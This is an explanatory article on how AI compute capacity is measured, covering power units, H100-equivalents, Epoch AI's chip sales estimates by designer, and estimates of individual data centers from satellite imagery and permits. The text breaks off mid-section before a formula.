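# Measuring AI compute capacity: units, and how planned build-outs compare with the existing stock

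## Power, chips and operations: the units and how they convert

AI compute capacity is the hardware available for training and running AI models. Utilities and developers measure it in megawatts and gigawatts of electric power, chip companies in chips shipped, and analysts who compare companies or countries mostly in arithmetic operations per second. These units give much the same picture for hardware of one generation, but they give different pictures across generations because each new generation of chips does more arithmetic per watt than the last. A comparison of today's hardware with a plan for several gigawatts at the end of the decade therefore depends on the unit chosen.

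### From the substation to the chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models need. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a countertop microwave, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that maintains public databases of AI hardware.

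The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and network links, and the servers stand in racks. A standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and is a little over two meters tall. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its power draw at over 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws 10. Air cooling can't remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water loop, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. A substation connects the site to the grid, and rows of generators, usually diesel, provide backup power. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are within about 10 km of each other and share a hardware owner or an operator.

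One can measure the capacity of an AI data center by the power it draws, the number of chips it holds, or the number of operations those chips can perform per second.

Power is the natural unit for grid operators and others who supply it, because they need to know the load at the substation and have little reason to care which chips cause it. Outsiders can also often estimate power first, since permits list generators and satellite images show cooling equipment, even at sites where no one has disclosed the chips. But power is a poor guide to computing capacity. On Epoch AI's current list, the largest known site by power is an Amazon campus in Indiana, while the largest by operations per second is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

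Chip counts are useful for tracking how many units a factory can make, what buyers pay for them and how many cross a border, but they are a misleading measure of computing power when the mix of chips changes. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer units were more powerful. Sources also differ on what counts as one chip. Nvidia reported shipping six million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) interprets this as three million packages, because each package contains two pieces of silicon and Nvidia had counted both.

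AI developers want to know how large a model they can train and how soon, and operations per second come closest to measuring this. They also grow faster than power does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in power since mid-2024, and every seven months in computing capacity since August 2024. Power at the record sites has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so operations per watt have grown about 1.4-fold a year. Independent estimates of hardware efficiency are fairly close to this. Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in energy efficiency of leading chips at roughly 40%, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% for whole systems.

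### Four meanings of "a gigawatt"

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts. In statements about AI, "gigawatt" can refer to any of four quantities, and for the same hardware the largest is more than twice the smallest.

Total chip thermal design power (TDP) is the smallest of the four power figures. A chip's TDP is roughly the highest power that its specification allows it to draw continuously. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports a fleet's power as TDP multiplied by the number of chips. IT power covers all the computing equipment, so it adds the rest of each server, the network switches and the storage. Facility power is the capacity of the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Average draw is the site's mean power use over a year, which Epoch AI puts at 60 to 80% of capacity for most AI data centers because of idle time and maintenance.

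For Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak operation, Epoch AI has estimated each step. A server takes 1.53 times the power of its GPUs, the other IT equipment adds 14% to that, and cooling and the remaining overheads add another 40%. The product, 1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4, is 2.44. Chips with a combined TDP of one gigawatt then give these figures:

| Quantity | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Total chip TDP | The AI chips alone | 1.00 GW |
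| IT power | Chips, the rest of the servers, switches, storage | 1.74 GW |
| Facility power | IT equipment, cooling, lighting, electrical losses | 2.44 GW |
| Average draw | Use over a year, at 60–80% of facility power | 1.5–2.0 GW |

About 41% of the site's peak power reaches the GPUs. Ostrovsky (2026) likewise writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half goes to the chips, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. On the GB200 figures, the computing equipment around the chips takes 30%, slightly more than the 29% for cooling, lighting and losses combined.

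Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the total TDP of its chips. The true factor varies with the servers and the cooling. For the Nvidia H100, the dominant chip of 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies TDP by 1.82 to account for the other computing hardware, then by an overhead factor for the building. An overhead factor of 1.14, which it gives as the 2023 average for specialized AI facilities, brings the total to 2.07. The 1.4 from the GB200 example would bring it to 2.55. Two is at the low end of this range, so the rule tends to overstate how many chips a given grid connection can power.

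Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a building's energy overhead. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) defines it as the facility's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing adds 0.2 kWh for cooling and losses. Because the overhead scales with the IT load, an estimate of IT power that is 10% too high makes the facility estimate 10% too high as well.

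PUE varies considerably between sites. The average was 1.52 in the 2026 survey behind Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), though operators of new and very large facilities routinely report 1.3 or lower. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. These figures are averages over time, but a site needs enough capacity for the hottest days, when the chillers use the most power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore uses a "peak PUE", which is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Its default is 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

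The differences are substantial. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. If they drew 60 to 80% of their facility power on average, they would use about 12 to 16 GW. Epoch AI assumes a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

The power reserved in a utility contract can be higher still, because operators typically reserve enough for the theoretical maximum. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) models this "design load" using every server's maximum power and a PUE that the site exceeds only 1% of the time, then adds 5% for component failures. A reserved gigawatt is therefore an upper limit on what the machines will draw, plus a margin.

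### Operations per second and the H100-equivalent

A chip's peak operations per second are the most additions and multiplications that it can do in a second by its specification. Written out, the totals are unwieldy: one H100 does about two quadrillion. Epoch AI therefore divides by the H100 and states capacity in H100-equivalents, or H100e:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

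For a mixed fleet, one does this for each type of chip and adds up the results.

The formula uses the H100's "dense" rate, which is half the 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second that NVIDIA lists. The listed rate assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros in data arranged to contain many of them. Most AI work does not use that mode, so Epoch AI halves the figure. Using the dense rate for one chip and the sparse rate for another makes the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

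Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* gives the peak 8-bit rate of Google's seventh-generation TPU as 4,614 trillion operations per second. That is 2.33 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so one million of these chips amount to about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's rate, so it takes about one and a half of them to make one H100e.

The "8-bit" in the definition means that the chip represents each number with eight binary digits. Halving the number of digits reduces precision but roughly doubles the chip's speed. Common number formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI chose 8 because it understands that the major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers to both train and run models.

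Mostly the choice makes no difference to the ratio between two chips. At 16 bits the TPU7x does 2,307 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 990 trillion, and the ratio is again 2.33. There are exceptions. Google Cloud lists its previous model, the v6e, at 918 trillion in both 16-bit and 8-bit floating point, which makes it worth 0.93 of an H100 by one measure and 0.46 by the other. (Epoch AI also accepts a chip's rate for 8-bit integers, which can lift the rating of a chip like this.)

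Number formats cause more trouble in comparisons across years. Epoch AI says OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. It compares 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, with 2 × 10²¹ for Abilene. But the A100 figure is a 16-bit rate, and the Abilene figure is an 8-bit one. At 8 bits an A100 does about 6.2 × 10¹⁴, and the ratio drops to about 130. The higher ratio is defensible, since developers trained in 16 bits on the A100 and now often train in 8, but a factor of two in it comes from the change of format and not from more or better hardware.

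Total processing performance (TPP) avoids this problem by multiplying operations per second, in trillions, by the bit width. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, and its 16-bit rate gives the same result. American export rules use TPP as a threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review for sales to China of certain chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (BIS, 2026). Such applications had previously faced a presumption of denial. The TPU7x has a TPP of about 36,900, well above the limit.

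Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. It often limits how fast a model can generate text. Because peak operations don't measure it, Epoch AI has also built an index of chips' performance in running models, which uses Nvidia's GB300 as the reference chip and the GB300-equivalent as the unit.

### Turning a site's power into H100-equivalents

Going from power to computing takes one division:

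H100e = facility watts ÷ facility watts per H100e

A site's capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) is its total power divided by the power needed per H100e. That divisor is the chip's thermal design power (TDP) times an overhead factor, divided by the chip's rating in H100e. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts and a rating of 1. The rule of thumb for overhead doubles the TDP, which gives 1,400 watts of facility power per H100e. A 100 MW site full of H100s therefore holds 100,000,000 ÷ 1,400, or about 71,400 H100e.

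The more careful factors lower the result. At 2.07 the site holds about 68,900 chips, and at 2.55 it holds about 56,100, a fifth fewer than the rule of thumb gives. Mistaking the 100 MW for total chip TDP causes a larger error, giving nearly 143,000 chips.

Newer chips need fewer watts per H100e. Epoch AI's record for Abilene on March 24, 2026 lists 206 MW of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and 254,674 H100e. That is about 1,130 facility watts per H100e, so 100 MW of facility power would support about 88,000 H100e. For most sites, Epoch AI infers the chip type from who owns the site and when it opened, then calculates the number of chips from the power, so the watts per H100e largely reflect its assumptions about the hardware rather than a measurement.

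For a site that will open years from now, the divisor has to be a forecast, which is the source of most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes that operations per watt will improve 1.26-fold a year for systems several years ahead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gives 1.34-fold, and the record sites imply 1.4-fold; both are no less reasonable as starting points. Over four years, the three rates compound to factors of 2.5, 3.2 and 3.8. Starting from the Abilene ratio, a 100 MW site that opened in 2030 with new chips would hold between 220,000 and 340,000 H100e, compared with 88,000 for the same power in early 2026. Converting the plan at today's ratio would understate its capacity by more than half.

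### Stock, flow and the stages of a project

The stock is all the capacity that exists on a given date, and the flow is what a period adds, such as the chips sold in one quarter. Sales data are flows. One entry from You and colleagues, for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022, gives a median estimate of 147,645 chips, with a total TDP of 59 MW and a computing power of 46,554 H100e. Adding up all such entries gives a stock, from which one should in principle subtract the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that growth has been so fast that old chips make up little of the total. Sales growth supports this reasoning. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the last twelve months of sales would make up 60% of all the computing power ever sold, and the last twenty-four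 would make up 84%.

The same build-out can look small or large depending on the comparison. A project equal to a tenth of the current stock equals a sixth of the past year's additions. If it opens four years from now, the stock and annual additions will both have multiplied by then, so it will be a smaller share of each.

Epoch AI's sales figures are meant to count hardware that is ready for installation, and its research on data centers assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26% a quarter, so a total based on sales should be about 26% higher than a total of the chips in operation on the same day, even if both are accurate.

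Planned capacity is all capacity that is not yet operating, and how certain it is to be built varies widely. Announced capacity may be backed only by a company's statement. Permitted capacity has approval from local authorities, and the permits can indicate a site's power demand. An air-quality permit, for instance, lists the backup generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak load, though it increasingly falls short at the largest AI sites. Capacity under construction is visible in satellite images. Operating capacity is already running chips.

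Projects can shrink or stall at any stage before the last. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight data center in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four, and in January 2025 work stopped on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI includes a planned data center in its database only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. In practice, this limits its coverage to the next two or three years, so its totals of future capacity will be much lower than the total announced in press releases.

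A large campus is usually at several stages at once. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene site, planned to bring it to 1.2 GW. In March 2026 two buildings were operating, with the 288 MW of facility power given above, less than a quarter of the planned total. The third and fourth looked complete but were not fully in use, the fifth still had light construction work, and the sixth had no chillers. An accurate capacity figure for "Stargate Abilene" at that time could therefore have been either 1.2 GW planned or 288 MW operating.

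### Rates, totals and energy

Every unit of capacity so far is a rate, whereas a training run is measured by the total number of operations it takes to produce a model, however long that lasts. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second and FLOP for the operations themselves. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP.

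The 100 MW site of H100s has a peak rate of 71,400 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵, or 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, and would finish such a run in about eight days at that rate. Real workloads run below the peak. At a third of it, the run would take about 25 days, and a site with a tenth of the capacity could in principle do the same run in eight months. A claim that a cluster is large enough to train a given model can therefore be checked only if it specifies a duration.

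Energy, measured in kilowatt-hours, is power multiplied by time. Running the 100 MW site at full power for those 25 days uses 60 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing a year's energy by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power. Epoch AI's overview of data centers uses this to compare Abilene with Seattle, which consumes about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, an average of 1 GW. Ostrovsky also compares a data center with Seattle, and calls the 1.7 GW capacity of a Meta site approximately equal to the city's power consumption. Both figures for Seattle are right, because Ostrovsky's is the city's peak. The peak is the fairer comparison for a data center's capacity, since the site's average draw will be well below the announced number.

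## The world's stock of AI chips, estimated from sales

Most makers of AI chips don't publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue and prices. If a company earned $10 billion from a chip that costs $25,000, it sold about 400,000 of them. Epoch AI multiplies each count by the chip's rating to get H100-equivalents, then adds up every model and quarter since 2022 to estimate the world's stock. The revenue and prices are hard to determine because several of the companies disclose neither for their AI chips.

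### Nvidia's revenue, step by step

Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the total depends mainly on them. Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Epoch AI excludes networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips, and subtracts 1 to 5% from compute revenue to remove software and cloud rental. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, data center revenue was $115.3 billion, of which compute was $102.3 billion. Subtracting 3% from compute revenue leaves about $99.2 billion in hardware sales.

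The next step is to assign that revenue to chip models. Nvidia publishes no regular breakdown, but its executives give partial figures when they present results. The new Blackwell generation brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year. China accounted for about 13% of revenue, nearly all of it from the H20, a much weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. The remaining $75.3 billion came from the previous generation, Hopper, which here means the H100 and its higher-memory version, the H200.

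For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that an H100 or H200 cost between $25,000 and $32,000. Some reported prices were lower, such as the $20,000 to $23,000 that the research firm SemiAnalysis gave for the H100 after a price cut that year. Epoch AI's range is higher partly because it covers the H200, which cost more because of its extra memory. Another reason is that Nvidia sells some GPUs inside complete servers, whose other parts also count as compute revenue. An eight-GPU server costs about 38% more than its GPUs alone, but companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers, so this raises Nvidia's average revenue per GPU by much less than 38%.

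With prices from the middle of each range, the calculation for the year looks like this:

| Chips | Revenue | Average price | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| Blackwell (GB200) | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
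| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.02 million | | 3.58 million |

Epoch AI's own January 2026 table, which it calculated quarter by quarter from the full price ranges, also gives 2.67 million H100s and H200s for calendar 2024. The H20 figure is close to that of analysts cited by Reuters, who put that year's shipments at about one million. H20s make up a quarter of the chips in the example but only 4% of the computing power, so a unit count is of little use unless it is split by model.

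The result is sensitive to price. The same Hopper revenue would correspond to 3.0 million chips at $25,000 each and 2.35 million at $32,000.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and six million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell die (piece of silicon) as a GPU, and each package contains two, so the figure to compare with other sources is three million packages. The small print on his slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", and by that count a rack with 72 packages has 144 GPUs. An H100e rating applies to a whole package, so multiplying it by six million would overstate the total by 7.6 million H100e, about half of the world's stock at the time.

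| Through October 2025, without China | Huang's count | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs (packages) | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| Both, in units | 7.0 million | 6.8 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100e | 11.6 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but not in H100e, because each missing Blackwell counts two and a half times as much as each surplus Hopper.

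Huang also gave Hopper revenue as $100 billion, which works out at $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI allocates $126 billion to Hopper, or about $29,000 per chip. Part of the difference may come from rounding, server parts, or sales of the L40, a cheaper chip that the model leaves out.

The Blackwell gap is harder to explain. Rounding can't account for it, since 2.54 million packages would contain about five million dies, not six. The upper ends of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's table add up to only 2.97 million, so those intervals look too narrow for Blackwell. The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Moving the revenue from the 0.3 million surplus Hoppers, about $8.6 billion, would add roughly 0.2 million Blackwells and close about half of the gap. The assumed prices may also be too high. Dividing the model's Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion by three million chips gives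 $33,000 each, the bottom of the range that Epoch AI used for the GB200.

### The other designers

Until recently Google sold no TPUs, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year and has said that custom processors make up 65 to 70% of its AI semiconductor revenue, or about $8 to 8.5 billion. Subtracting roughly $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for Google. For 2025 the estimate is around $12 billion.

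Epoch AI has to estimate the price of a TPU from its production cost. It adds up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts, then assumes that Broadcom keeps around 60% of the selling price as gross margin. The resulting estimates are that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7. One research firm had estimated $8,000 for the v7, and at that price the same spending would buy 50% more chips. The split between TPU models is also uncertain and rests largely on conversations with experts.

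Errors in the estimate for Google affect the estimated world total more than its spending suggests, because Google pays so little per unit of computing power. A billion dollars buys about 230,000 H100e of v6e chips, but only about 59,000 H100e of Nvidia's GB300s. A billion-dollar error in Google's budget therefore changes that total almost four times as much as the same error in GB300 sales.

Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on the number in two large data centers that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic and an estimate of their share of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI noted in its table that it was relatively confident the total was over two million. In February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI responded in March by cutting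 its estimate by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.74 million H100e, which was close to 5% of the world total.

The Amazon figure is more certain now, although "landed" could mean either delivered or running. There is still no estimate for the newer Trainium3, and estimates of the number of older Amazon chips produced in 2024 range from 200,000 to a million. Each of those older chips is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so the wide range has little effect on the total.

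AMD reports revenue from its AI GPUs and its ordinary server processors as one figure. The best evidence for the GPU portion is the company's statement that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that GPUs made up 25% to 53% of data center revenue, depending on the quarter. It then estimates the number of chips sold by dividing GPU revenue by prices that range from about $6,000 for the MI300A to $30,000 for the MI355X.

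Epoch AI bases its Huawei estimate on analysts' differing chip counts rather than a revenue model. For 2025, it estimates about 200,000 of the Ascend 910B and 600,000 of the stronger 910C, which together equal 530,000 H100e, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. It follows SemiAnalysis on the 910C because that firm's work is the most detailed. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each model, or only about 390,000 H100e in total. The US Commerce Department's figure was lower still, at 200,000 chips in all. Both estimates fall below Epoch AI's interval, which therefore understates how much informed observers differ.

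Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer added to the dataset after its first release, publishes how many units it sells. Its 2025 total of 117,436 includes small chips for embedded devices. Epoch AI estimates from revenue, at about 471 yuan per chip, that there were 7,204 of these, and subtracts them. The remaining 110,232 are data center chips rated at about 0.26 H100e each, or about 29,000 H100e in total. That is about 0.25% of the world's sales that year.

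Epoch AI's January 2026 table adds up as follows:

| Designer | Main evidence | H100e sold through September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported compute revenue, estimated prices | 10.7 million | 64% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue, estimated production costs | 2.8 million | 17% |
| Amazon | Size of its data centers | 1.5 million | 9% |
| AMD | Partial revenue disclosures, estimated prices | 1.0 million | 6% |
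| Huawei | Analysts' unit counts | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Total | | 16.5 million | |

Using Amazon's disclosure lowers Amazon's row to roughly 0.9 million and the total to about 16 million. Even if Huawei's true figure were half the estimate, the total would fall by less than 2%. Among the uncertain inputs, the price of Nvidia's Blackwells and Google's budget affect the total most.

### The total, by date

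Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced the first release, which put the stock at more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. The chips' combined TDP was over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average power consumption. As a rule of thumb, a data center needs twice the TDP of its chips, so this stock needs more than 20 GW.

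Dividing 10 GW by 15 million gives an average of about 670 watts of TDP per H100e, slightly less than the H100's own 700. Blackwells and recent TPUs need only about 400 to 550 watts per H100e. The average stays high because the stock also contains many less efficient chips, such as the H20, which needs almost 2,700 watts.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales from the start of its records through the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e, including over 10 million in 2025. It also estimates that roughly 20 million physical chips had shipped by late 2025. The two figures happen to be nearly equal because the average chip is rated at about 1 H100e. Nvidia accounts for half of the chips and two thirds of the capacity, so its chips average about 1.3 H100e each, while other companies' chips average about 0.7.

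Epoch AI last updated the sales data on November 24, 2026. That month it reported that compute capacity, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, the stock would have grown from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 32 million in mid-2026. Applying the same rate to the January table's figure of 12.6 million for mid-2025 gives a similar result, 33 million. If the rate held, the stock reached about 40 million at the end of September 2026.

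Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Why the published growth rates differ

The same research group has published growth rates of 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 3.3 and 6 for what sounds like one quantity.

| Growth per year | What grew | Stock or flow | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Installed Nvidia chips | Stock | 2019 to 2024 |
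| 3.3× | Quarterly sales, all designers | Flow | 2022 to 2025 |
| About 6× | Quarterly sales | Flow | 2023 |
| 2.5× | Quarterly sales | Flow | Since 2024 |
| 2.6× | All chips sold to date | Stock | Year to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold annual growth trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, although it introduces the figure as the growth of "total available computing capacity", which suggests a stock. The 90% interval runs from 2.7 to 4.1. The gap between 3.3 and the later 2.5 comes mostly from the different periods they cover. In the January table, sales rose about sixfold, from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, as Nvidia's H100 replaced the A100 and demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth average out to (6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3), or 3.3-fold a year.

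Wider coverage probably accounts for some of the 3.3 as well. The data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024, and those three made up a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of that year. Their addition to the data shows up as growth in the trend. Epoch AI considers the effect on the growth rate likely minimal, because these designers accounted for under 10% of chip production at the time. That is about right for their share of all chips sold up to then, but the trend is based on quarterly sales, where their share was larger.

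The growth rate of 2.3, with an interval of 2.2 to 2.5, comes from an earlier Epoch AI study with a different method. Epoch AI combined Nvidia's revenue since 2019 with a database of known computer clusters to work out which chips had been sold. It then estimated the installed stock in 16-bit operations per second, assuming a three-month delay before installation and subtracting chips as they wore out.

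When sales grow at a steady exponential rate, the installed stock grows at the same rate, but when sales suddenly speed up, the stock grows more slowly than sales. In that earlier series, the stock grew only 1.7-fold during 2023, when sales grew about sixfold, because new H100s were joining a large base of A100s. In 2024 the stock grew 2.7-fold. The gap between stock growth and sales growth in 2023 is somewhat exaggerated, because the older study counted more than twice as many A100-generation chips for 2022 as the newer sales table does.

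Sales of AI computing power have grown because buyers are spending more and getting more computing power per dollar. Based on figures in Epoch AI's study of prices, spending on AI chips rose from $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, or about 1.8-fold a year. If the total computing power sold grew 2.5-fold a year, computing power per dollar grew about 1.4-fold a year. Performance per dollar hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

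This unevenness makes it hard to tell whether growth is now slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chips, called Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### How far the total could be off

Most of the 90% intervals in the dataset, each for one chip model in one quarter, span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's are narrower, typically spanning a factor of 1.4, and some of Google's exceed three. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum of many entries, but an error in a chip's price affects all of its quarters in the same direction. The disclosures by Nvidia and Amazon are a better guide to the accuracy of the estimates. Huang's figures suggest that the estimate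 for Nvidia was about 7% too low in H100e, while Amazon's figure showed that the estimate for Trainium2 was 80% too high.

The newer table can also be checked against the earlier study, in which Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's installed stock at the end of 2024 at 3.9 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations per second. At about 990 trillion per H100, that equals 3.9 million H100e. Adding the Nvidia chips in the newer table sold by September 2024, which allows three months for installation, to those installed before 2022 gives 3.8 million. The two methods use different prices and different evidence on the mix of chips, so their agreement supports those two steps. It can't reveal an error in Nvidia's reported revenue, which both methods use.

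The sales total includes chips that have since been retired, and there is little evidence on how long chips last. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) followed 18,688 GPUs in the Titan supercomputer and found that each GPU failed once every 2.9 years on average. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about one per GPU every nine years. Many such failures are repairable, so actual lifetimes should be longer. Epoch AI used a mean lifetime of five years, and found the same growth rate when it tried three and nine years.

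How retirements are treated barely affects the estimated stock at the end of 2025. If every chip had stopped working after three years, the stock would have lost the chips sold in 2022, about 0.3 million H100e or 1.4% of the total. Removing everything sold before 2024 would reduce the total by only 8%. Retirements would matter much more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then be a larger part of the stock.

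Chips also stop being used to train frontier models before they are taken out of service. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. Owners can still use such chips to run models or train smaller ones.

Epoch AI's total omits some chips, which makes it too low, but Epoch judges that the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's capacity. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Intel's Gaudi3 has specifications roughly equal to an H100's, and the company hoped to sell up to 250,000 in 2025. That would have added only about 1% to the total, and Intel probably sold fewer, since it later wrote off $361 million of inventory. The total also excludes Microsoft's Maia, the chips of start-ups such as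 Cerebras and Groq, and gaming GPUs.

About 4 million of the 20 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025. With the usual lag of one quarter between sale and use, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. This correction is larger than the one for retired chips or the one for missing designers, and it lowers the estimate, whereas including the missing designers would raise it.

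Measuring chips by 16-bit instead of 8-bit operations would hardly change the total, because the performance ratios between nearly all the important chips stay the same. Cambricon's chip is an exception and would rise from 0.26 to about 0.35 H100e, but this would add only 12,000 H100e across all units sold through 2025.

Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit operations changes the estimate noticeably because Blackwell chips have a fast 4-bit mode and the H100 has none. The milder of two ways to account for this uses TPP, which multiplies operations by bit width. A GB300 counts as about 3.85 H100s by TPP, compared with 2.53 by 8-bit operations, based on the prices and performance per dollar that Epoch AI lists. The GB200 stays at about 2.5. The sales and spending figures imply that Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, so the change would raise the estimate of the world's stock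 from 20 million to 22 million H100e.

The other way is to count 4-bit operations and assume the H100 handles 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed. A GB200 is then worth about 5 H100s and a GB300 about 7.6. With roughly 1.9 million GB200s sold as well, the stock at the end of 2025 comes to about 32 million H100e, 60% more than by the 8-bit measure. This larger figure applies only to work that developers can do in 4 bits, and it still measures peak arithmetic, with no allowance for memory bandwidth. The difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit totals will widen as Blackwell and later chips replace Hopper in the stock.

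## Three data centers measured from outside: Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Horinger

Chip sales give a worldwide total, but locating the chips requires evidence about individual data centers. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW, using satellite images, permits and company statements. The evidence varies a lot from site to site. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the owner has disclosed how many chips it installed. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has no cooling plant measurable by satellite, but an executive has given a chip count. For Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the estimate depends on cooling towers and on assumptions about which chips Huawei had available.

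### From cooling equipment to H100-equivalents

Nearly all the electricity that a server uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. Epoch AI buys high-resolution images, identifies the type of cooling and counts the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then predicts each unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. The step to IT power is:

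IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because the same equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which don't count as IT.

For a Google building in Omaha, the model's estimate of cooling capacity closely matches the figure implied by a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, for which the model predicts 210.5 MW of cooling. The permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry counts three gallons a minute as one ton of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so the permitted flow amounts to 211.7 MW.

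A data center's power can also be estimated from the capacity of its substations, gas turbines and backup generators. At OpenAI's Abilene site, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

The next formula converts IT power to chips:

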